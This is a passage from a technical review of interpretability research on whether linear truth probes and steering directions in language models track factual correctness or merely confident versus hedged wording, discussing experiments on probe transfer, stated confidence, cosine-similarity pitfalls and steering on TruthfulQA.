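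The most interesting difference is whether the probe reads statements from a dataset or the model's own answers. A model can often identify a dataset's false statements as false, but its own wrong answers are usually ones it rated as likely. To detect these errors, a probe may have to rely on signs of internal uncertainty, which could differ between recalling a date and doing a calculation. Azizian and colleagues present their probes as a way to measure uncertainty.

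Bao and colleagues tested the probe on one set of self-generated answers, sampling 20 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of a set of trivia questions. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right, compared with 55.3% of all the answers. That means it accepted about 93% of the right answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. The probe helped, but much less than its scores on simple statements would suggest.

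Training on several tasks at once had different effects in the two studies that tried it. Cho and colleagues found that a Mistral-7B probe trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.394 on three other datasets, and that training on several datasets, excluding the one being tested, raised this to 0.806. Probes on the older GPT-2 models barely improved. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, where it did much worse than a probe trained on that task. A set of 16 small neural networks with a mechanism for choosing between them did no better. The contrast between the two results fits the idea that detecting a model's own mistakes is more task-specific than recognising false statements, but the studies also used different datasets and models.

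"Orthogonal" also overstates how unrelated the directions are. Azizian and colleagues call probes nearly orthogonal when the cosine of the angle between them is below 0.5. Their Qwen model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 would be far from chance. They also used logistic regression, which adjusts a probe's direction to cancel out distracting features. Two tasks with different distracting features could therefore produce quite different probes even if the model represented truth the same way in both.

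Still, poor transfer is a practical problem whatever its cause. In the same study, probes trained on other tasks accepted 34% of incorrect answers on average, and in the worst fifth of cases they accepted 69% or more. A stricter way of setting the threshold reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

None of this directly shows whether a probe follows tone, because a probe that reads truth can fail on a new task if the model represents truth along a different direction there, and a probe that reads tone can succeed if right answers happen to sound more confident in both tasks. Other features of the text can mislead a probe in the same way. Cho and colleagues found that a probe trained on TruthfulQA scored below chance on HaluEval, while a new probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99. They took this to mean that the model represents correctness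 in both but along different directions. But answer length strongly predicts correctness in HaluEval's question-answering set, so the new probe may have learned to detect short answers instead.

### Has anyone tested hedging directly?

The direct test would be to run a truth probe on hedged, neutral and boosted versions of the same true and false statements. No published experiment appears to have done this.

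The closest study is *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026), which took 500 questions from a medical exam dataset, each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model rewrote each question-answer pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical-note shorthand, and casual internet English with words like "tbh" and "lol". This gave 4,000 items in which style and truth were independent. The study trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on all four versions of the other 100, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

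Average AUROC was 0.095 lower on the other three styles than on textbook prose, with average drops for individual models ranging from 0.064 to 0.126. The result was similar when a different language model did the rewriting, and it also held for questions written by members of the public. AUROC fell further on other exam datasets, by 0.12 and 0.21. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the truth direction is largely robust to style.

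The study may slightly underestimate the drop, because it chose the best layer separately for each style using the test questions. A more basic limitation is that it calculated AUROC only within each style. Within-style AUROC can stay perfect even when style outweighs truth in comparisons between styles, so the study can't settle the question of tone.

The styles also differ mainly in formality and vocabulary. "Tbh" ("to be honest") marks sincerity, but the study did not systematically vary how certain the answers sounded, so it does not show whether a probe that works on slang also works on hedged wording such as "perhaps".

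*Manufactured Confidence* (2026), which studied how AI memory systems turn rumours into confident records, gives some evidence that a hedge and the fact it qualifies can both be easy to read. One of its experiments used another kind of model, an embedding model, which converts each sentence into a single vector for searching. By the usual measure of similarity, a hedged claim about a person's access rights was as close to the confident version as an equally confident paraphrase was. Yet a linear classifier could perfectly separate hedged claims from confident ones, and could also tell which access level a claim mentioned. The experiment didn't involve a truth probe, so it doesn't show whether one would react to the hedge.

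The missing experiment would be easy to run. Cho and colleagues could replace "To be precise," and "Simply put," with openings like "I'm not certain, but" and "Without a doubt," and otherwise follow the crossed design. Simple statements about cities would be better material than TruthfulQA, whose answers already contain stylistic cues. Given what Haller and colleagues found about perplexity, a lower AUROC among hedged statements could just mean that the wording was unusual. Comparing the average scores of hedged and unhedged true statements would give clearer evidence.

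## Do models represent expressed confidence separately from correctness?

Whatever its training data, a linear probe can separate truth from confident tone only if the model represents them along different directions. Several studies have measured how separate expressed confidence is from correctness inside a model. One examines hedged wording, and the others mainly examine stated confidence, the number or label a model gives when asked how sure it is.

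### A direction for hedged wording

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction that controls how much doubt a model's answers convey. They define the verbal uncertainty of an utterance *U* in a context *C* as

VU(*U* | *C*) = 1 − Pr(*P* | *U*, *C*)

Here *P* is the proposition the answer puts forward, and Pr(*P* | *U*, *C*) is the probability a listener would assign to *P* after hearing the answer. For example, as an answer to "What is the 29th largest city in England?", "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has higher verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth".

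Taken literally, this definition mixes tone with truth. A listener who knows Australia's capital would give "It is definitely Sydney" a probability near zero, so the answer would count as highly uncertain even though it doesn't sound doubtful. In practice, Ji and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B score the doubt in each answer and averaged the scores over several answers to the same question. The scores agreed well with a second measure, the similarity of each answer to typical expressions of uncertainty. Refusals such as "I don't know" also scored high, although they put forward no proposition.

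For internal uncertainty, they used semantic entropy. The researcher samples several answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing, so that each answer in a group implies the others. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

If 11 of 20 answers name Sydney and the other nine name Canberra, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If the other nine are split evenly among Canberra, Melbourne and Perth, it is 1.18. If all 20 answers mean the same thing, it is zero.

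In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. The PopQA figure probably understates how closely the two are related. A model that refuses a question every time sounds very uncertain, but its semantic entropy is near zero because all its answers mean the same thing. Llama 3.1 8B refused 42.8% of the PopQA questions and less than 10% of the questions in the other two datasets. The 70-billion-parameter version refused only 14.0% of the PopQA questions, and its correlation on that dataset was 0.59.

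To find the direction, Ji and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged each model to express uncertainty. They selected the questions with the most and least hedged answers and recorded the activation at the last token of each question. The direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, scaled to length 1. From the middle layers onwards, the two groups formed clearly separate clusters, and the directions from the three datasets were similar.

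The activations come from before the answer, so this direction describes a model that is about to hedge, not one that is reading a hedged sentence. The direction may also be confounded, because the two groups contain different questions, and the questions that get hedged answers are presumably harder or more obscure. A difference in means picks up any such property, just as a truth probe picks up tone.

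Steering gives better evidence that the direction is related to expressed doubt. In all three of the smaller models tested (7 or 8 billion parameters), adding it made the answers sound less certain and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction from TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets.

Ji and colleagues then used the vector to correct answers that a detector had flagged as likely hallucinations. They added more of it the further a question's semantic entropy exceeded its verbal uncertainty, with both on a common scale, and none when the answer already sounded uncertain enough. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages over the three datasets were:

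| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and confidently worded | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Wrong, with any wording | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| Right | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Refused | 19.1% | 27.9% |

Confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points, but only 3.4 points of that came from the model hedging its wrong answers. The other 6.7 points match a fall in wrong answers of any kind. Refusals rose by 8.8 points, which equals that fall plus the 2.1-point drop in right answers, so about two thirds of the improvement came from refusing to answer. The vector may represent refusal as much as hedging, which would make sense if refusals were common among the "uncertain" examples. Ji and colleagues attribute the loss of right answers to noise in the entropy, since samples that agree on the answer can add different details and make the model look more uncertain than it is.

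Part of the effect also didn't depend on the vector's direction. Steering with random vectors of the same strength reduced confident errors on TriviaQA from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the real vector reduced them to 19.0%. On NQ-Open, random vectors reduced them from 40.2% to 35.2%, and the real vector to 26.2%. Random vectors achieved about three quarters of the real vector's reduction on TriviaQA and about a third on NQ-Open. Since the method steers only answers that are probably wrong, almost any disturbance may reduce confident errors somewhat.

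Verbal and internal uncertainty also provided partly different information about errors. A classifier that used both detected hallucinations better than either measure alone in eight of nine model-dataset combinations, though often only slightly. The labels counted refusals as non-hallucinations, so verbal uncertainty may have helped partly by identifying refusals.

### A direction for stated confidence

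Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied confidence expressed as a number rather than through wording. One of their three prompts asks the model to solve a problem, another asks it to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it is that it could solve the problem, and a joint prompt asks for both.

They trained two probes with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. The accuracy probe used activations from the end of the solving prompt to predict how often the model would get the problem right in 50 attempts. The confidence probe used activations from the end of the rating prompt to predict the number the model would report. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions and the confidence probe up to 85%.

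The cosine between the two lists of weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has good information about its own accuracy but doesn't use it when it states its confidence. When they steered each reported number towards the accuracy probe's estimate, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on maths problems fell from 35.1 to 3.3 points for Mistral-7B, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B.

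Miao and Ungar got different cosines in a second comparison. They computed one direction as the difference in means between questions with high and low stated confidence, and the other as the difference in means between questions with high and low accuracy. With the rating prompt, the cosine between the two rose to +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it was negative in every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that working on a problem interferes with judging one's own confidence.

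There are two reasons to be cautious about that explanation. The joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, so the model had not yet written any reasoning. The change of sign could also come from the data. Suppose that the model has a direction *a* for accuracy and a direction *c* for stated confidence, at right angles and equally long, and that accuracy and stated confidence have a correlation of ρ across the questions. The two differences in means then point along *a* + ρ*c* and *c* + ρ*a*, and their cosine is

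2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

A correlation of 0.13 would give a cosine of +0.26, and a correlation of roughly −0.35 would give a cosine of about −0.63. The joint prompt may have led the model to report high numbers on questions it tends to get wrong, while *a* and *c* stayed at right angles.

Miao and Ungar also used steering to change the confidence that a model states. On maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B reported an average confidence of 45.3 without steering. This rose to 85.8 when they added their vector and fell to 18.2 when they subtracted it. They built such vectors by comparing activations for the same question under 11 versions of the rating prompt, some of which told the model to be very unsure of itself. Because the question stays the same, its difficulty can't explain the differences in activations, which is an advantage over Ji and colleagues' method. But the prompts give different instructions,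 so the vector may partly represent having been told to be cautious.

In these experiments the model only reported a number. When it also had to solve the problem, stronger steering of its confidence lowered its accuracy more. The intervention therefore affected more than confidence in that setting, whatever the cosine between the directions.

### Why a cosine near zero is weak evidence

Two random directions in thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine near zero, because the cosine's standard deviation in *d* dimensions is 1/√*d*. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) confirmed this by sampling random pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 98% of random pairs would have a cosine between −0.04 and 0.04, so Miao and Ungar's result is what we would expect from two unrelated directions.

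Poor estimates of the directions could also produce a low cosine between the accuracy and confidence probes. Suppose a researcher computes a difference in means from 500 statements in each class, with 3,584 dimensions, a noise variance of 1 in each dimension and a true difference of length 2. Sampling noise then adds a random vector with a length of about 3.8, and the estimate has a cosine of only 0.47 with the true direction. If two directions with a true cosine of 0.5 are each estimated from independent samples like this, their measured cosine will be about 0.11. Researchers can check for this problem by fitting the same probe on separate halves of the data. If the two resulting accuracy probes have a low cosine with each other, a low cosine with the confidence probe is little evidence that the model represents confidence and correctness separately.

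Even when directions are estimated perfectly, comparing them can mislead, because one property can lie along several orthogonal directions. Suppose a true statement adds 1 to each of two coordinates, a false one subtracts 1, and each coordinate has independent noise with a variance of 1. A probe that reads only the first coordinate and a probe that reads only the second have a cosine of zero, yet both are truth probes with an AUROC of 0.92, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5.

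Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found something similar in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a single probe on statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They then removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each classified all five kinds of statement well.

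They recommend another measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For probes with weights *w_A* and *w_B*, it is

*w_A*ᵀ Σ *w_B* / √(*w_A*ᵀ Σ *w_A* · *w_B*ᵀ Σ *w_B*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. It ignores differences between the probes in dimensions where the activations hardly vary, and there are many of those: the activations had 8,192 dimensions, but Ying and colleagues put the effective number below 100. When they trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, this measure explained 98% of the variation in the resulting AUROC. The ordinary cosine explained 56%.

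Miao and Ungar ran removal tests, which are also more informative than a cosine. Using the same activations, they found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted confidence. After they removed the accuracy directions, a new confidence probe explained 96% to 99% as much variance as before, depending on the layer. After they removed the confidence directions, a new accuracy probe explained 72% to 96% as much. Removing a property's own directions left almost none of its explained variance, so those directions did contain the relevant information.

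The separation was not complete. Some layers lost more than a quarter of the information about accuracy, and a combination of scores from one set correlated with a combination from the other at up to 0.40, although the angles between the two sets were about what random sets would give. Still, these tests support Miao and Ungar's conclusion much better than the small cosine does.

### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

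Three papers from Google DeepMind study stated confidence in more detail. In these papers, "verbal confidence" means a number or a label such as "almost certain" that the model gives in reply to a question, not the wording of its answer.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked when a model computes the number it gives as its confidence. They mainly tested Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. A model processes text from left to right, so at the line break it can't use the request that follows.

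Steering the activation at the line break still changed the rating the model later gave. Replacing that activation with one from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence question, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. The same interventions at the next token had no effect. With a shortened prompt, Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the final token's access to earlier parts of the text. Blocking access to the question and answer changed the first token of the rating about 10% of the time, no more than a control did, while blocking access to the line break changed it up to 21% of the time. They conclude that the model evaluates its answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

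The stored result reflects more than how probable the answer's words were. The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures based on word probabilities together explained 10%.

Kumaran and colleagues also used another model to check that none of the answers contained hedging words, so their confidence vector can't come from hedges in the text. The check doesn't show whether the same vector would make the model hedge in free writing, so it leaves open whether wording and stated confidence depend on the same internal state.

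### Correctness or commitment?

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's stated confidence, such as 90%, mostly shows how ready the model is to stand by its answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be right. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later they saw each answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. The probability that the model assigned to its chosen option predicted both about equally well.

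A gap like this could arise trivially if a model abstains whenever its estimate of being right falls below some threshold, because the estimate then predicts the decision perfectly even when it predicts correctness poorly. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that option probability could predict. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUROC 0.49). Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither.

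That last step doesn't seem to follow. If a model bases its decision on the same noisy estimate that it reports, errors in that estimate will affect both. The remainder would predict abstention but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found. The result therefore shows that part of stated confidence affects the model's behaviour but is unrelated to correctness. It doesn't show whether that part is a separate readiness to commit or a persistent error in the model's estimate. Either explanation poses the same practical problem for anyone who uses stated confidence as a guide to truth.

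Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B's activation just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. One predicted whether the answer was correct, and the other predicted whether the model would later abstain. The abstention probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 at its best layer, while the correctness probe levelled off at about 0.66. The cosine similarity between the two probe directions was −0.01. Because the correctness probe was so weak, its direction may be poorly estimated, so the cosine alone is weak evidence that the model represents the two separately.

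Steering provides separate evidence. Kumaran built one vector from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low option probability. In the relevant layers of Gemma 4, the cosine between the two was 0.35 to 0.48. If *v* is the stated-confidence vector and *l* is the option-probability vector scaled to length 1, the part of *v* at right angles to *l* is

*v* − (*v* · *l*) *l*

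This orthogonal residual keeps 88% to 94% of the original length. Steering along it towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect. Kumaran suggests this is because the model already abstained too rarely for the rate to fall much further. Steering along the corresponding residual of the option-probability vector also changed how often the model abstained. In Gemma 3 27B, the cosine was about 0.80, which would leave a residual with only 60% of the original length. Kumaran did not steer along it because the result would have been hard to interpret.

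The experiment shows that the effect of the stated-confidence vector doesn't depend on the component it shares with option probability. The residual could still contain information about correctness, because other directions orthogonal to *l* may carry it.

Earlier steering results have a similar ambiguity. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used a vector to steer Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. But abstaining was one of the options, and they built the vector by contrasting questions according to how much more probable the best answer was than abstaining. The vector therefore represents a tendency not to abstain as well as confidence in an answer.

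### A pre-registered comparison

All these studies assume that a model has a definite level of stated confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested that assumption using hypotheses and pass criteria they had fixed in advance. They gave factual questions and maths problems to five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They compared the models' stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers and with a probe's predictions of that agreement from the activations.

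The data did not support the hypothesis that stated confidence differs systematically from the other two measures depending on features of the question, such as its length or whether it contains a date. No pattern recurred across models and question sets. The models appeared to understate their confidence far more often than they overstated it (90 cases against 9), largely because their rescaled stated confidence almost never exceeded the cut-off of 0.5. Without a cut-off, the average difference between stated confidence and agreement was close to zero, and none of the question features predicted it.

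Two other hypotheses failed. The first was that different ways of asking a model for its confidence would rank its answers similarly. Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels, and for a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. They had required correlations of at least 0.60, but the highest was 0.247, between the labels and the choice. The correlation between the number and the choice was −0.069. Almost nine in ten of the numbers were 90 or higher, and even then the models passed 26.8% of the time. The second was a prediction about which measure would be best calibrated, but the three were too similar to rank. A fourth hypothesis, about the layers at which the probe begins to work, was partly supported, and a fifth could not be tested because the base model used only two of the five labels.

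These results are in tension with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by its answer. The difference may be due to the models, since stated confidence can predict little in small models that nearly always report 90 or more. Whatever the reason, a "stated-confidence direction" found with one rating format may not be the direction for another.

Stated confidence was also almost unrelated to the internal probe, with a rank correlation of 0.086. But the probe may partly read what kind of question the model has received, so the low correlation may not be evidence of separate representations. On factual questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that the probe, at the first layer where it worked, did no better in 9 of 11 cases than a classifier that used only the question's word counts. Ji and colleagues and Miao and Ungar also took their activations before the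 model had answered, so their directions may partly reflect the kind of question too.

### What separate directions mean for a confounded probe

If a model does represent truth and tone separately, it helps to distinguish each feature's representation vector from its probe vector, as Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) do in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. The representation vector is what the feature adds to the activation, and the probe vector is the list of weights that reads the feature out. The paper proves that the two can point in quite different directions, and that linear probes can read many features accurately even when their representation vectors are nearly parallel. A probe for one feature has to be nearly at right angles to the other features' representation vectors, but it doesn't have to be at right angles to their probes.

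A small example with two dimensions shows the difference. Let truth add *t* = (1, 0) to the activation and let confident tone add *c* = (0.8, 0.6), so that the two overlap with a cosine of 0.8. Here are two pairs of probes:

| Truth probe | Tone probe | Cosine between the probes | Effect of tone on the truth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| (1, −1.33) | (0, 1.67) | −0.8 | 0 |

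The first two probes are orthogonal, yet tone affects the truth score almost as much as truth does. The second two are far from orthogonal, but tone doesn't affect the truth score at all. The cosine between an accuracy probe and a confidence probe therefore doesn't measure how much tone affects the truth score. That effect is *θ* · *c*, where *θ* is the truth probe's weights and *c* is the change in activation when a hedged statement is worded confidently. To measure it, a researcher can subtract the activation of a hedged statement from that of a confident version of the same statement, and apply the truth probe to the difference.

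Separate representations also don't protect a probe from confounded training data: in the earlier illustration, the difference in means pointed along *t* + ρ*c* although *t* and *c* were at right angles. But separation does make the fault cheaper to repair. If a researcher knows *c*, subtracting the part of the probe that lies along it leaves a probe that ignores tone:

*θ*′ = *θ* − (*θ* · *c* / |*c*|²) *c*

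When *t* and *c* are at right angles, this subtraction turns *t* + ρ*c* back into *t*. When they overlap, it also removes part of the truth signal. With a truth signal of length 1 and a noise variance of 1, the repaired probe has an AUROC of 0.92 if the cosine between *t* and *c* is 0, but 0.80 if the cosine is 0.8. At a cosine of 1, it would be at chance. Overlap also matters for steering. In a simulation in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), changing one feature came closer to having only the intended effect when the features overlapped less.

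The repair depends on an estimate of *c* that isn't mixed with *t*. In the earlier illustration, *t* has length 1, *c* has length 2 and ρ is 0.5. If the researcher estimates the tone direction from the same confounded statements, the estimate points along *c* + 0.5*t*, because confident statements are more often true there. Removing it from the probe overcorrects. A hedged true statement now scores 1.06 and a confident true one 0.35, while a hedged false statement scores −0.35 and a confident false one −1.06. The probe classifies all four correctly, but it scores hedged statements higher than confident ones with the same truth value.

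Comparing confident and hedged versions of the same proposition avoids this problem, because both versions have the same truth value as long as the hedge does not change the claim. Ji and colleagues' direction would be a poor substitute, since it comes from different questions and from before the model answers. A direction for stated confidence, such as Miao and Ungar's, would help only if it overlapped with the direction for hedged wording, and none of these studies compares the two in the same model.

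## What do interventions on a truth direction show about tone?

A researcher can also test a truth direction by shifting the model's activations along it and observing the output. If the shift changes which answer the model gives, the direction carries more than tone. If it only makes the model hedge or refuse, the direction may represent tone, even if a probe that uses it classifies accurately.

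Suppose a model answers "It is definitely Sydney" when someone asks for the capital of Australia, and a researcher then adds the truth vector to its activations. The new answer might be any of these:

| Answer after the push | Right city? | Wording | Acceptable to a rater who objects only to false claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is definitely Canberra. | Yes | Firm | Yes |
| Perhaps it is Canberra. | Yes | Hedged | Yes |
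| Perhaps it is Sydney. | No | Hedged | Possibly |
| I have no comment. | No | Refusal | Yes |

Only the first two answers show that the push affected the choice of city, but all four could raise a truthfulness score. Researchers therefore have to score correctness and wording separately, and count how many wrong answers became right and how many became refusals.

An intervention experiment also needs a control for disruption. Adding any large vector to a model's activations disrupts the model, and its least certain answers will change first. Adding a random vector of the same length measures this effect, which can be large, as it was in the hedging experiment by Ji and colleagues.

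Some studies add an orthogonal control, a random vector with its component along the truth direction removed. In thousands of dimensions that component is almost zero anyway, so this control hardly differs from an ordinary random vector. For tone, a more useful control splits the truth vector *v* using a tone direction *c*, which the researcher estimates from confident and hedged versions of the same statements. The researcher separates *v* into the part along *c* and the remainder, then pushes the model's activations along each. If pushing along the remainder still corrects answers, the effect doesn't depend on the tone component.

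Even when an intervention changes a model's answer, it may have done so by changing the tone, because wording can influence what comes after it. Zhou and colleagues changed GPT-3's accuracy by starting its answers with different expressions of certainty. An intervention that makes a model begin with "I think it's" might therefore change the city it names next. Limiting the answer to a single word avoids this problem.

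### A test with one-word answers

In their steering test, Marks and Tegmark showed LLaMA-2 two labelled examples and then had it label a statement about a Spanish word TRUE or FALSE. They shifted the model's activations at the last word of the statement and at the full stop.

Let *D* be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. If *D*⁺ is its average for true statements, *D*⁻ its average for false ones, and *D** its average for false statements after the push, the effect is

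(*D** − *D*⁻) / (*D*⁺ − *D*⁻)

For example, if *D*⁺ is 0.8, *D*⁻ is −0.6 and the push raises the false statements to 0.59, the effect is 0.85. A push that only made the model undecided would bring *D** to 0, giving an effect of 0.43. An effect well below 0.5 could therefore mean only that the model became undecided, while an effect near 1 means that it switched its answer.

| Training data and method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
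|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

In the smaller model, the difference-in-means direction had a much larger effect than the logistic regression direction, though the two were about equally accurate as probes. In the larger model the gap was smaller, and the logistic regression direction was slightly better at making true statements look false.

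Part of the gap may come from the lengths of the vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement's representation would raise the probe's score to that of the average true statement. For a probe direction at an angle *α* to the difference in means, this gives a vector of length |*μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻| cos *α*. The vector is therefore longest along the difference in means, and half as long along a direction 60 degrees away.

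Probe accuracy was a poor predictor of intervention effects in another case too. Adding "smaller than" statements to a training set of "larger than" statements made probes more accurate on the Spanish statements. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, the added statements reduced the effect of intervening with the difference in means from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53.

The likelihood rows in the table use directions from probes that were unreliable at detecting truth, yet one of these directions had an effect of 0.70. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability are so closely correlated in the Spanish statements. The experiment is good evidence that its best directions do more than add doubt, but pushing along a direction can change a model's verdict even if that direction doesn't represent truth.

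### Steering free answers

In free answers, the model chooses its own wording. Cho and colleagues trained a correctness direction on 200 TruthfulQA questions and used it to steer six chat models on the other 617. They added the vector at every token in one layer, at strengths from −5 to +5. Qwen2-7B's error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at −5 and 52% at +5. The table gives the error rate at −5 minus the rate at +5, in percentage points, so a positive number means fewer errors at +5.

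| Model | Learned direction | Random | Random, orthogonal to learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The learned direction beat both controls in every model, so disruption alone is an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect is less certain, because with 617 questions the difference between two error rates has a standard error of about 2.8 points if the samples are treated as independent. The results for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, taken individually, could be due to chance, although a question-by-question comparison might be more precise. The headline figure of 9.1 points also covers the full range of steering, and steering forwards improved on the unsteered Qwen2-7B by only about 4 points.

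The scoring of answers is a larger problem for the question of tone. Cho and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared more tokens with TruthfulQA's correct answers than with its incorrect ones, and they did not score hedging separately. TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation more often than its false ones, and for some questions the reference answer is "I have no comment". An intervention that made the model say "no" or decline to answer more often could therefore look like a gain in correctness. The direction came from the same kind of answers, so it may well push the model toward these responses.

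Cho and colleagues had reason to doubt this measure. In another experiment, on 300 free answers from Qwen2-7B, keyword overlap and a language model judge often disagreed about which answers were right. Cho and colleagues therefore did not report the probe's accuracy on free answers, but the steering result relies on keyword overlap alone.

### When refusing counts as truthful

*TruthfulQA* makes this problem worse because it counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting something false (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). An expression of uncertainty or an irrelevant truth can therefore qualify. A model that answered "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful by this standard, so Lin, Hilton and Evans also rate whether each answer is informative.

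In their own results, the largest GPT-3 model gave true answers to 20.4% of the questions with an ordinary question-answering prompt and 58.1% with a prompt that told it to be truthful. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. True but uninformative answers accounted for 34.5 of the 37.7 percentage points gained.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used this benchmark to test one of the first methods for steering a model towards truth. Attention in each layer is split into several heads, which work in parallel. Li and colleagues trained a truth probe on each head of LLaMA-7B and picked the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate. As the model wrote each token, they shifted each of these heads' activations along the direction from its mean for false answers to its mean for true ones, by 15 standard deviations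 of the activations along that direction.

They reported three measures: truthfulness, truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, and accuracy on a multiple-choice version, where the model has to give a true answer the highest probability. The figures are percentages before and after steering. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

| Model | True | True × informative | Multiple choice |
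|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 25.7 → 25.9 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

Dividing the second score by the first gives a rough measure of informativeness. It fell from 97% to 89% for LLaMA-7B, from 99% to 98% for Alpaca and from 93% to 84% for Vicuna. Uninformative answers therefore explain almost none of Alpaca's gain and about a third of Vicuna's. "I have no comment" became more common as Li and colleagues strengthened the intervention. A researcher who tuned the method for truthfulness alone could therefore end up with a model that mostly declines to answer.

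A change in tone could still raise the combined score. The score penalises refusals, but a hedged answer can avoid a false assertion and still be relevant enough to count as informative. Multiple choice is a better check because the model doesn't write anything, and the gains there were much smaller. For LLaMA-7B, truthfulness rose by 17.5 points and multiple-choice accuracy by 0.2. The two gains needn't match, since ranking fixed answers is a different task from writing one, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the improvement was in how the model answered.

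Random directions can't explain the gain. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, a random direction at its best strength raised truthfulness only to 32.3%, compared with 45.1% for the difference in means and 36.3% for the probe weights.

The results on other benchmarks are stronger evidence that the direction encodes more than caution. Without new training, the same vectors raised LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. Because the questions were multiple-choice, the model could not gain by declining to answer. GPT-4 wrote the false options for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, so the right and wrong answers may have differed in style, but this problem doesn't affect the MMLU result.

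### The best probe may not be the best push

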